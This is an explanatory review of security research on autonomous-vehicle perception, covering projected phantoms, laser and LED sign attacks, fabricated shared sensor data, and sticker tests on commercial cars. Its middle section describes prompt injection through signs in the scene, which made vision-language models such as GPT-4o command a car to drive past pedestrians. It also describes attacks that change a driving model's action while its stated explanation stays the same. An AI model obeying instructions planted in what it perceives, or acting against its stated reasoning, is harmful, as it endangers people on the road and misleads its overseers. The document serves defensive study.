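A police officer or road worker can overrule a traffic light with an arm gesture. *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues, 2020) describes how software can read such gestures. The software reduces the person to a 3D skeleton, a set of joint positions, and a network classifies the skeleton's movement at every time step. The movement matters because a raised arm can be part of a signal to stop or to come forward.

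The team recorded several actors performing 250 gesture sequences of 16 to 90 seconds each, and used the recordings to evaluate eight network designs. That amounts to between about one and six hours of gestures, which is little data for a task where people improvise.

A skeleton shows what a person is signalling but not whether they have the authority to do it. A separate classifier could detect a uniform, but high-visibility vests are cheap, and road workers and volunteers at an accident may not wear a uniform. No published test appears to have used a false gesture to mislead a gesture recogniser or a complete vehicle.

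A vehicle that obeys a false gesture to stop loses time and may surprise the driver behind, while one that obeys a false gesture to go could enter a junction against a red light. A cautious design would treat a gesture to go only as permission, and would keep the vehicle stopped while its sensors showed other traffic in the way.

### Projected people and signs

A projector can make a sign or a person appear where there is none. In *MobilBye* (2019), researchers used a projector mounted on a drone to mislead a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera that warns the driver but doesn't drive the car. The device, fitted to a Renault, reported a speed limit of 90 km/h on a city road where the limit was 30.

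The team also projected 21 odd speed limits, most of which drivers would never see on a road. The device ignored 15 of them but read 69 as 60, 88 as 80 and 190 as 110. It seems to have matched these images to signs it could already recognise, with little or no check on whether the original number was plausible.

Nassi and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, extended the idea to projected pedestrians and to road signs that appeared for a fraction of a second on a digital billboard. These phantoms also affected commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) of the time. The detectors had not malfunctioned in the usual sense, because a good picture of a pedestrian has most of the features that a detector learns to look for, and their training had not taught them to reject flat images.

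Their proposed defence uses four small neural networks to reject phantoms, each checking a different property of the detected object. The context network checks the surroundings, since a road sign should be on a post, not in a treetop. The surface network checks for texture that doesn't fit, such as bricks showing through a face. The light network checks whether the object is unusually bright, as projections often are. The depth network compares successive frames, because a solid object shifts against its background as the car moves, while a picture on a wall doesn't shift against the wall. A fifth network combines the four results.

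Some later attacks would have to get past fewer of these checks than others. *bAdvertisement* (2022) hides a phantom road sign in a printed advertisement. An attacker could alter the advertisement by breaking into a printing company's network, without visiting the road. The print reflects ordinary daylight, so the light check has little to detect, but the context check could still reject a speed limit in the middle of a poster.

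*PHANTOM* (2025) uses anamorphic images, drawn to look like solid objects from one viewpoint. In the CARLA simulator, the attack succeeded every time in sunny and cloudy conditions when the car was 7 to 8 metres away, and 50 to 100 per cent of the time in the evening and at night when it was 4 to 7 metres away. The tests covered speeds from 20 to 50 miles per hour, and the paper argues that the illusion takes effect too late for the vehicle to respond safely.

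The short range also limits the damage. At 50 miles per hour, or about 22 metres per second, a car covers 7.5 metres in a third of a second. Even if it braked at 7 metres per second squared for that whole distance, it would slow by only about 2.5 metres per second before it drove over the picture. A car at 20 miles per hour could stop before reaching it. In either case, the main danger is that a driver close behind could hit the car. A vehicle with LiDAR would measure a flat road where the camera detected an object.

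Projected lane markings are harder to check with LiDAR because real markings are flat too. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports a test that projected false lane lines onto a track for eight seconds, and describes large steering deviations as the typical sign of this attack. The steering deviates because the model is built to follow lines.

### Altering a real sign or traffic light

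An attacker can also leave a genuine signal in place and change how the camera records it. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes GhostStripe, a system that lights a traffic sign with a rapidly flickering LED. As with flickering light aimed at the lens, the camera records stripes that people at the roadside don't see. The system adjusts the flicker's timing to the camera and the car's movement. In experiments, the recogniser misread the sign over consecutive frames, which is more serious than misreading a single frame.

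The most dangerous mistake a vehicle can make at a traffic light is to read red as green. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a study of printed patches that attack traffic-light detectors, reviews earlier work with lasers. One team aimed a laser at a vehicle's camera and could make red look green or green look red, but turning green to red worked better. The attack also required keeping the laser synchronised with the camera and aimed at a moving car. Another team aimed the laser at the traffic light instead, and succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time against one recognition model at low vehicle speeds. That team tested only whether the model could recognise the colour in an image of the light, and did not test finding the light in the scene.

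### Signs that give orders

Sign detectors used to choose from a fixed list, such as stop signs and speed limits, so they could not interpret a handwritten instruction to drive on. A vision-language model can read that instruction, and it has been trained to follow written instructions. An attacker can exploit this by putting an instruction into material that the model was only supposed to examine, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

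*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) puts such instructions on signs in the scene. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) calls the study the first academic exploration of this kind of attack on AI systems that control machines. The attack is black-box, but the attacker knows the standing instructions that the vehicle's software gives the model.

Simply holding up a sign often fails. In one example, the model correctly kept the car stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, but a sign with the same word in slightly different colours changed its answer. The researchers therefore optimised wording and appearance together:

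choose π to maximise the number of images i for which f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = tᵢ

Here π is a combination of wording and colours, g places the sign in image Iᵢ, p is the software's standing instruction, f is the model and tᵢ is the command the attacker wants. Another language model first proposes short phrases and learns from which ones work. A search procedure then tries combinations of those phrases with different colours, keeps the best and tries more like them. The same sign has to work in many images, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the camera will record.

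For the driving task, the team used questions from DriveLM, a research system in which a model is asked about objects, likely movements and risks in six camera images, and then for a driving action. The team put these questions to two general-purpose models without extra training for driving, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weights InternVL2.5 8B, using still images from nuScenes with the sign added digitally.

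The reported success rate of 81.8 per cent is the share of tests on the images used to design the sign in which GPT-4o gave the attacker's command. The tests did not involve driving a vehicle, although The Decoder wrote that an autonomous driving system ignored pedestrians in 81.8 per cent of cases and made risky manoeuvres. The figure also includes cases where the attacker wanted the car to turn or stop. With only commands to proceed, the rate was 84.2 per cent.

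The result hardly changed on images the researchers had kept out of the design process. The table shows the percentage of tests in which each model gave the attacker's command.

| Test | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, attack | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New street images | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Small vehicle, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
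| Small vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

GPT-4o's result is strong evidence that the sign changed its answer. InternVL's result is much weaker evidence, because on new street images it gave the attacker's command a third of the time without any sign. The attack raised that rate by 18 percentage points, but the paper reports a spread of about 15 points on both the rate with the sign and the rate without it.

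Much of the signs' success came from their wording. In the tests with commands to proceed, phrases from the search succeeded 66.2 per cent of the time on GPT-4o when shown in plain colours. Even a phrase picked at random from the list succeeded 58.3 per cent of the time once the team had optimised its colours. The signs also worked in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English, so bystanders who don't know the language might not notice anything wrong.

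The small-vehicle test adds printed paper, a real camera, changing light and lens distortion. The team put a second robotic vehicle in front of the first, so that the right command was to stop, and fixed the sign either to that vehicle or beside the route. GPT-4o generated a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by advice to go ahead because the sign suggested it was safe. The success rates are based on commands generated from photographs taken by the vehicle's camera, so they don't measure collisions. The comparison photographs left out the objects that carried the signs, so the test had no control with a blank or irrelevant sign.

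The only closed-loop test used a simulated drone, which landed on an unsafe roof in 92 per cent of runs when a sign there labelled the roof safe. No car had an equivalent test, in which repeated decisions, a separate obstacle detector or a hard limit on the planner could have stopped a bad command.

Removing text from the images would block the attack, but it would also stop the vehicle from reading a road worker's handwritten sign. Requiring proof of who wrote a sign doesn't suit a public street either. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the vehicle must decide whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. The same reasoning supports treating a wave to go only as permission.

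### Do driving models obey what they read?

In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) found that general-purpose models differ substantially in how far text in an image misleads them, and they argue that no single defence will suit all models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models whose accuracy fell by 26 per cent on average when misleading text appeared in the picture. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 both date from 2024. The older results don't show whether the risk has since risen or fallen, because newer models may read signs better but may also have more training against injected instructions.

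A vision-language-action model built for driving learns from examples of driving to produce a path, and may have little practice in carrying out written requests. NVIDIA's Alpamayo, for example, receives camera images, the vehicle's past movement and a fixed text prompt, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). It then writes out its reasoning and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Words in the street could reach the model only through the camera images.

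*Language2Drive* (2026) tested whether such models follow instructions given to them directly as text. SimLingo, the agent that stopped for the patterned T-shirts, fully carried out its instruction in 30 of 384 simulated runs. LMDrive did so in 47 of its 384 runs and Impromptu-VLA in one. To check whether the systems responded to the words at all, the test also gave each one two alternative instructions in the same situation. SimLingo completed both alternatives in 2 of 192 pairs, and the other two systems did so in none.

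A model that so rarely follows a direct instruction seems unlikely to follow a stranger's sign as readily as GPT-4o did. However, full success in this test required a complete manoeuvre, and SimLingo's rate was 48.7 per cent on a looser measure. An attacker may need only a moment of hesitation or acceleration. Driving models also learn to respond to official signs, so a false sign that resembles one could work even if a written sentence doesn't.

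No published study appears to have tested written instructions in the scene against a vision-language-action model trained for driving, although the literature is growing fast and one may exist. The closest work, *ReasonBreak* (2026), instead altered the text given to driving models and found that their reasoning and planned paths both got worse, with more safety-critical failures. Cleaning up the text before the model received it prevented many of these errors. The paper leaves attacks through the camera image to future work.

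The effect on a vehicle on the road is even less certain. Waymo's EMMA, the research prototype based on Gemini, takes only camera images and text instructions (*CLAP*, 2026), so a sign could in principle influence everything it does. The commercial fleet uses a separate network to detect objects, so a sign might affect how the software interprets a blocked road without removing a pedestrian from its list of objects. No company appears to have published a test of its deployed system with misleading text.

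An engineer might hope to catch such an attack by reading the model's stated reasons, since GPT-4o openly cited the sign. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) shows that this would not catch every attack through the image. Its method finds the direction a in the model's internal state that changes the driving action most, then removes the part that would also change the written explanation:

d = a − (the part of a that affects the text)

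The two kinds of change are almost independent, so very little has to be removed. Altering the image, or only a small patch of it, to push the state along d changed the action, while the explanation stayed the same word for word. The method needs detailed knowledge of the model and uses a calculated pattern, whereas *CHAI* uses readable words. Even so, a log of plausible explanations does not prove that a driving model acted for the reasons stated.

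## Can a vehicle trust what other vehicles tell it?

A parked van hides a pedestrian from an automated vehicle, but an oncoming car has a clear view. If that car sends its sensor data by radio, the automated vehicle can slow down before the pedestrian comes into sight. Researchers call this collaborative perception. Better cameras or LiDARs couldn't do the same, because neither can see through a van. But sharing data also gives an attacker a way to deceive the vehicle without a laser, a printed pattern or any object in the road.

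Vehicles can share data at the same three stages at which a single vehicle combines its sensors. Raw LiDAR points carry the most detail but take a lot of bandwidth. A list of detected boxes takes little bandwidth and works between vehicles with different detectors, but it leaves out anything the sender's detector missed. Learned features are a compromise, and most research uses them. In simplified form, the receiving vehicle calculates

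y = g(f(V), f(A), f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ))

Here V is the receiver's own sensor data, A is the data from one other vehicle, and X₁ to Xₙ are the data from the rest. The other vehicles process their data with the function f before sending it, and g merges all the data and outputs y, a list of detected objects. An attacker who controls the vehicle that collects A sends f(A) + δ instead of f(A), choosing δ to cause a particular error in y.

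### What a digital signature proves

Standards for connected vehicles provide for signed messages. The sender calculates a signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver can use it to check that the holder of the key sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way. This stops an outsider with a radio from impersonating a vehicle.

Signing messages doesn't stop an owner who tampers with their own vehicle, or an intruder who has taken over its software. They alter the data before the vehicle signs the message, so the signature on the false data is genuine. The signature is also valid when a vehicle sends wrong data by mistake. For example, if somebody uses a laser to hide a car from the sender's LiDAR, the sender will sign and transmit data with that car missing.

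Vehicles could run their perception software on protected hardware that prevents the owner from altering the software and certifies its results. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* argues against this because it needs dedicated chips and adds too much delay. The hardware would also certify results based on false sensor readings.

### Adding and hiding vehicles

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) showed that one dishonest participant could add or hide a vehicle at a chosen place. When vehicles shared LiDAR points, the attack software calculated where the attacker's laser pulses would have landed if the false scene were real. When they shared features, it used knowledge of the detector's internals, which the attacker has because every participant runs a copy. In both cases, the software prepared each false message one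 frame ahead because the attacker can't wait for the other vehicles' current data.

The team ran 300 simulated traffic scenarios for each goal. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

| Data that vehicles share | Adding a false vehicle | Hiding a real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR points | 86.0 | 87.3 |
| Learned features | 90.0 | 99.3 |
| Finished detections | 98.7 | 0.3 |

The test for adding a vehicle was lenient, since any detected box that overlapped the chosen place at all counted as a success. The last row shows an advantage of sharing finished detections. An attacker can add a false box to the list, but can't hide a real vehicle by leaving out its box if an honest vehicle still reports it. When vehicles share features instead, the attacker's numbers mix with those from honest vehicles before detection and can cancel them out.

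The researchers also recorded eight scenarios with three cars at Mcity, a test town at the University of Michigan, and replayed them through Baidu's Apollo. In one, a false vehicle appeared in 76 per cent of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped during a right turn to give way to it. In another, the attack hid an approaching vehicle for 45 frames and failed for the last 5, too late for Apollo to avoid a collision in the replay.

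### Comparing maps of free and occupied space

The same team proposed a defence in which each vehicle also sends a simple map that labels the area around it as free, occupied or unknown. The receiver looks for places that one vehicle labels free and another labels occupied. It then merges the maps and compares them with the detected objects, raising an alarm if

area of a detected box that lies in free space > threshold

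or if an occupied area on the road has no box around it. An attacker can send a false map to match the false data, but can't change the maps that honest vehicles send.

The paper's headline detection rate is 91.5 per cent, but its detailed results give 81 to 84 per cent for the attacks in the table. The check works less well for pedestrians. They cover so little ground that small map errors look like an attack, and the false alarm rate was about 12 percentage points higher than for vehicles.

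The check needs at least one honest vehicle that can see the place in question. If the attacker reports a car behind the parked van and no other vehicle can see there, every honest vehicle's map labels the area unknown, so nothing contradicts the report. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this verification asymmetry, meaning that shared data are most useful where the receiver is least able to check them.

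In the 2023 simulations, maps from honest vehicles covered 95.6 per cent of the area within 30 metres of the receiver, which left an attacker few places where false data would go unchecked. But each scenario contained three to five connected vehicles. A receiver whose only partner is the attacker has just its own map to check the attacker's data against.

The maps can also help an attacker, who receives them like every other participant and can work out which areas no honest vehicle can see. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, trained a network to use the maps to choose where and when to attack. The map check caught 83.5 per cent of false vehicles from an earlier attack but only 32.0 per cent of those from the new one. When the attacks hid real vehicles instead, the rate fell much less, from 90.1 to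 78.2 per cent, probably because some honest vehicle can usually see a real one.

Checking messages over time recovers part of the lost protection. Lin and colleagues designed an attack that sends data matching what the receiver can see and alters the data elsewhere. It got past two defences based on agreement between vehicles in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. Their defence also checks whether objects appear, jump or vanish implausibly between frames, and keeps a trust score for each sender. It recovered nearly all of the lost detection accuracy on one simulated dataset but only 43 per cent on another. Trust scores also require each sender to keep the same identifier, but designers of connected vehicles generally want identifiers to change regularly to prevent tracking.

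In Lin and colleagues' real-world recordings, which involve only two vehicles, the defence recovered all of the lost accuracy by rejecting the attacker, which left the receiver with only its own sensors. Its average precision was then 0.55, compared with 0.53 when it had an honest partner. For that model and dataset, the receiver would have lost no accuracy by ignoring its partner from the start.

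### Moving a real car by half a metre

Attacks in blind areas have a practical weakness, because the places a vehicle can't see tend to be some way off. In a typical case from *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim. The paper describes an attack on a car that is close to the victim and in plain view.

The attacker alters the shared features so that this third car appears up to half a metre from its true position. If a 4-metre-long car is shifted half a metre sideways, the false box covers about 2 square metres of free space. This is below the roughly 2.7 square metres that the researchers give as a typical alarm threshold for the map check. A whole false car would cover about 7 square metres, which is above the threshold.

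A shift of half a metre matters because the vehicle predicts movement from a series of boxes, as with the parked car whose box drifted towards the road. Shifting the boxes towards the victim's lane makes a safe car seem to be cutting in, and shifting them away can hide a car that is moving in.

The attacker controls one participating vehicle and knows the shared perception model, but doesn't know the victim's tracker, predictor or planner, so they use a substitute predictor. In every frame, the attacker's software observes the traffic, forecasts how it will develop, and calculates which false positions would bring the third car's predicted path closest to the victim. It then sends the altered features. Recalculating in each frame corrects for errors in earlier shifts.

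The researchers first tested single frames, with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres. The detected box overlapped the intended false position by more than half in 75 to 94 per cent of cases on OPV2V, a simulated dataset, and in 76 per cent on V2X-Real, a dataset recorded from real vehicles.

They then ran three-frame attacks in 102 simulated and 45 real scenarios, with the shift limited to half a metre. The table shows how often the forecast put the third car within 3 metres of the victim, a distance the researchers treat as close enough to trigger emergency braking. AttFusion, V2VNet and CoBEVT are models that merge the shared features.

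| Model and data | Attacker knows the predictor | Attacker can query the predictor | Attacker uses a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 24.5 | 18.8 | 50.0 |
| V2VNet, simulated | 46.1 | 28.4 | 38.2 |
| CoBEVT, simulated | 38.2 | 23.5 | 45.9 |
| AttFusion, real | 11.1 | 6.7 | 9.1 |

Only the last column matches the attacker described above. In those tests, the attacker planned against GRIP++, but the victim used Trajectron++, which reacts more strongly to errors in a track. This difference matters because attacks planned with a substitute often did better than those planned with full knowledge. The column therefore shows that the attack carries over to another predictor, not that knowing less helps the attacker.

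The real recordings gave much lower rates, equivalent to between three and five scenarios out of about 45. The paper's headline figure of "up to 50%" comes from simulated data. One likely reason for the gap is that the attack had to shift the forecast farther in the real scenarios. Without an attack, the forecast brought the third car to within about 7 metres of the victim on average in those scenarios, compared with about 4.6 metres in the simulated ones.

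The team ran the attack in a closed loop in the CARLA simulator to see how a vehicle would respond. A false cut-in made the victim brake on a clear road in 9 of 12 cases. The victim slowed by 11.7 km/h on average within a second, a deceleration of about 3.3 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but less than half the deceleration of an emergency stop.

The simulation of the more dangerous direction used a stopped vehicle that slightly blocked the lane, so it did not test a hidden cut-in. The attack delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases, and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. Some runs ended in collisions at 12 to 14 km/h. In other runs, the attack failed because the stopped vehicle reappeared in its true place between altered frames or because the victim had enough room anyway.

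These runs show an effect on the whole driving system, but the attacker was the victim's only partner, so no honest vehicle could contradict the false position. The researchers list other limits: they used open research software, they did not test end-to-end driving models, and the attack needs a suitable car near the victim.

### Checking one object at a time

Existing defences rarely detected the half-metre shifts. With each defence set to give false alarms in 5 per cent of normal cases, the map check detected 5 to 13 per cent of the scenario attacks. Two defences that compare whole feature maps detected 4 to 8 per cent, which is little better than chance. The attack changes less than a thousandth of the feature map, so its effect disappears when averaged over the whole map.

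The team's own defence checks only objects that could affect the victim's path. If the merged data and the victim's own sensors disagree about such an object, the defence compares the vehicles' features in that small area. It caught 58 to 84 per cent of the scenario attacks in simulated data and about half in the real recordings. A false alarm rate of 5 per cent is also high for a system that may check an object ten times a second. At that frequency, each object that reached the final comparison would trigger a false alarm every two seconds on average.

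An attacker can avoid this check by sending weaker false features. In the single-frame simulated tests, the defence caught only 9 to 15 per cent of these attacks, but these attacks succeeded 42 to 68 per cent of the time instead of 75 to 94 per cent.

A simpler remedy would be to ignore other vehicles' data about anything the receiver can see well. This would defeat the half-metre attack, because the third car is in plain view. The paper describes this approach as an open problem because the receiver must judge reliably what it can and can't see. The receiver would still accept reports of false objects in its blind areas, but its planner could limit the harm by treating a reported object as a reason to slow down and never relying on a report of empty road to proceed.

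### Casting suspicion on an honest vehicle

Defences that compare vehicles' views treat a vehicle that disagrees with the others as faulty or dishonest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploit this in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, using a physical object that LiDAR detects from some directions and misses from others. When one honest vehicle misses the object and the others detect it, the defence wrongly flags the vehicle that missed it. The attacker doesn't need access to any vehicle or message, but the researchers designed the objects with full knowledge of the detector and the defence.

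The defences flagged the honest vehicle or gave its data less weight in up to 87.76 per cent of scenarios. Average precision in detection fell modestly, by at most 6 percentage points over the full benchmark. The loss would matter most if the excluded vehicle were the only one with a view of a pedestrian. A more sensitive check catches smaller lies but is also easier for an attacker to use against an honest vehicle. Liu and colleagues partly remedy this by leaving disputed areas out of the trust calculation, which reduced the attack's success by 35 to 100 per cent.

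*All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) drops the assumption that any particular vehicle is honest and estimates how many are malicious. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) argues that consistency checks between vehicles should be a core requirement of shared perception. The results above support this, provided designers don't treat disagreement as proof that a vehicle is malicious.

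### How much do vehicles share in 2026?

The radio technology is well established. In 2017 the mobile-network standards body 3GPP standardised direct communication between vehicles, and Zhang and colleagues' 2023 study mentions road trials in Germany, France, the United States and Japan. Standards for sharing sensor data also exist. But a message giving a car's own position and speed is much simpler than the shared features in these experiments, so the number of connected cars would be a poor measure of how widely collaborative perception is used.

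No public figures appear to exist for how many vehicles exchanged sensor data on ordinary roads in 2026. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* cites investment by companies including Huawei, Bosch and Qualcomm, but treats large-scale deployment as still to come. The attacks in this section therefore threaten a system under development more than today's robotaxis. They could be hardest to detect when vehicles first start sharing data on the road, because there would seldom be an honest third vehicle nearby to contradict a false message.

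## Do these attacks work on production vehicles?

Nearly all the attacks described so far, including those on shared sensor data, targeted open research software. It is harder to judge whether they would work on a car that people can buy or hail, and the strength of the evidence depends partly on how closely each test resembled such a car.

### From recordings to robotaxis

Researchers can test an attack in five main settings. The table runs from the least to the most like ordinary traffic.

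| Setting | What a success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | A model errs on real sensor data | Whether a vehicle would brake or swerve, since nothing in a recording reacts |
| Simulation | An error changes how complete software drives | Whether real sensors, materials and people would behave the same way |
| Research vehicle | Real sensors pick up the attack and, in a closed loop, the vehicle reacts | Whether a product with other sensors and software would react, or react at higher speed |
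| Commercial driver-assistance system | The attack gets past a product's secret software | Whether the driver would correct the error, and whether other models or software versions share it |
| Robotaxi in service | The attack gets past everything the company has installed, in real traffic | Whether another company's fleet would fail too |

A more realistic setting doesn't always give stronger evidence. The cardboard trials used a real LiDAR mounted on a car, but the car could not react, so a closed-loop simulation would have shown more about braking. The tests of misleading signs used a small robotic car that drove along the corridors of an engineering building, according to UC Santa Cruz. Neither the car nor its software was a product. Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing and short trials among the main gaps in the field.

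### Fooling the detector without running the stop sign

Attacks on stop signs can be much less effective against a vehicle than against its detector alone. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five pairings of a published attack with a detector. They printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often each detector missed them. They then ran a driving system in a simulator and deleted the sign from its detections at the measured rates. The system had a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard controllers.

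The most effective of the five attacks hid the stop sign from its detector 71.2 per cent of the time, and the average across all five was about 45 per cent. In simulations at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, however, the car never crossed the stop line.

The 71.2 per cent is an average over nine distance ranges, and this detector could not find even an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres. It missed the unaltered sign about 66 per cent of the time on the same measure, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points. Another attack had a larger effect, but not at the distance where a car would need to detect the sign in order to stop. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4 per cent of frames, which was enough for the tracker to keep tracking it.

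The team then designed an attack that accounted for the car's braking distance and the sign's apparent size during the approach. This raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks therefore failed to cause any violations more because they were poorly designed than because the driving system was robust.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, tested attacks on stop-sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. They too found that model-level and system-level results often contradicted each other.

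### Where attacks lose their effect

The general findings of Zhang and colleagues explain much of this loss. An attack has to cause the right error, sustain it and do so in a scene where it matters:

P(harm) = P(right error) × P(it lasts, given the right error) × P(the scene makes it dangerous, given both)

If the three chances were 80, 50 and 10 per cent, an attempt would cause harm 4 per cent of the time.

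Causing the right error is difficult because attackers usually design an attack on a computer but carry it out on a road. Light, weather and sensor noise change how a printed pattern looks to the camera, and a laser can miss. For example, some attacks slow down a LiDAR detector in simulation by adding carefully calculated false points, but Zhang and colleagues consider it unclear whether a real laser could place those points reliably. Attackers also rarely know a vehicle's exact sensors, software or current state, although many studies assume white-box access.

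An error must also last, because trackers and filters are built to correct brief ones. For instance, an attacker spoofing a satellite signal often starts with a small position error and increases it gradually so that the filter accepts it. If the spoofed signal drops out halfway, the attacker may have to start again.

The traffic scene matters most for errors that affect planning indirectly. A phantom car directly ahead is a reason to brake on almost any road, but a missed stop sign endangers somebody only if somebody is crossing, and a late detection matters only if the two vehicles are closing fast enough. In Zhang and colleagues' diagram for hidden signs, the error leads to a traffic violation only if the vehicle has no map that shows the sign. These conditions make harm rarer, but an attacker can wait for a suitable scene or arrange one.

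These findings are expert judgements, not measurements. Two specialists analysed each attack separately and then resolved their disagreements. Fifteen other researchers each reviewed the analysis of a paper they had written or knew well, and 93 per cent rated the correctness of the survey's findings good or very good. Only 53 per cent approved of how the diagrams handled uncertainty, and readers would need information about uncertainty to estimate how often an attack succeeds.

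### Extra steps in Apollo

Test pipelines often consist of one published detector, one tracker and one predictor. Complete driving software has more steps, and more than one method for some of them. Apollo, for example, also smooths tracks and selects among several predictors. Zhang and colleagues report that Autoware also switches between algorithms to suit the scene.

Smoothing weakens some attacks much more than others. If the software averages an object's last five positions, a single error of 1 metre moves the average by only 0.2 metres. But a box that drifts 0.3 metres every half second still has an apparent speed of 0.6 metres per second, with its averaged position lagging by one second. Apollo's smoothing may work differently, but any method that preserves real movement will also preserve false movement that follows the same pattern. Apollo's smoothing should therefore hinder the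 cardboard attack, which relies on a sudden jump, more than the camouflage that shifts a car's box a little further in each frame.

Apollo's use of more than one predictor is a separate obstacle. An attack designed for the learned predictor has little effect while Apollo is forecasting from lane information, and someone outside the vehicle can't see which method is in use. An attack can still get past these steps, since a false lane change made Apollo 6.0 brake in simulation.

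### Thirty attacks on four cars

The most informative test of commercial cars is in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). The researchers borrowed or rented four cars with cameras that read traffic signs. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four of these five models they used: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

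The team tried to hide a stop sign or a 25-mile-per-hour speed limit sign from the cars with printed stickers. They made the stickers using three published methods, each applied to two publicly available detectors because the cars' own software was secret. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, so there were five pairings of car and sign and 30 combinations in all. The team tested each combination three times on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour.

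An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when its driver needed it, which meant before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. The tests therefore did not measure braking or steering.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time and the other 28 failed every time, an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. In the original papers, the same three methods had fooled unfamiliar detectors 51.6 per cent of the time on average. Those earlier rates were also a poor guide to which method would work. The method with the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original test but failed against all four cars here. One of the two successes came from the method with the lowest rate, 18.9 per cent.

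The team ran each combination only three times, which leaves the true success rates uncertain. At 95 per cent confidence, a combination that failed every time could still have a success rate of up to 63 per cent, and one that succeeded every time could have a rate as low as 37 per cent. The consistent failures across so many combinations are stronger evidence than any single result. The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four.

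### Signs that the car remembers

Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears, which may explain some of the failures. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. A tracker normally drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its location.

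To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car could detect it. To make a false sign appear, it only has to work once. If the approach contains m such moments, and the attack has the same independent chance x of working in each, then

chance of hiding a sign = xᵐ

chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If an attack has an independent 50 per cent chance of working at each of five moments, it has a 3 per cent chance of working at all five, which hiding a real sign requires, and a 97 per cent chance of working at least once, which is enough to make a false sign appear. In practice, successes tend to cluster, because a sticker that works at 20 metres will often work at 18, so the gap between the two rates is probably smaller.

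The team used fuller versions of these formulas to reassess the three methods with printed signs and open detectors. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, estimated success at hiding a sign fell from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent for one method, and from about 50 to under 7 per cent for the other two. For one of the methods, the team had designs both for hiding a stop sign and for making a false one appear. Against unfamiliar detectors, they estimated a 12.4 per cent chance of success for hiding and 64.2 per cent for a false sign. They tested only sign-hiding on the four cars, so the 6.67 per cent figure doesn't measure how the cars would handle false signs.

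Memory can't explain all of the failures, as a comparison of the cars shows.

| Car and sign | Remembers the sign for a minute | Successful combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Only one car was fooled by any of the attacks, and it had this memory. The only car without the memory resisted every attack. A simpler explanation for many of the failed attacks is that stickers designed for one detector often don't work on another.

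The low speed may also have made signs harder to hide than they would be on a road. Suppose a car can read a sign from 40 metres away and needs one second to memorise it. The car has about 18 chances to do so at 5 miles per hour, but only 3 at 30 miles per hour. An attack with a 90 per cent chance of working in each second would then hide the sign in 15 per cent of approaches at the lower speed and 73 per cent at the higher speed.

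### Other commercial systems

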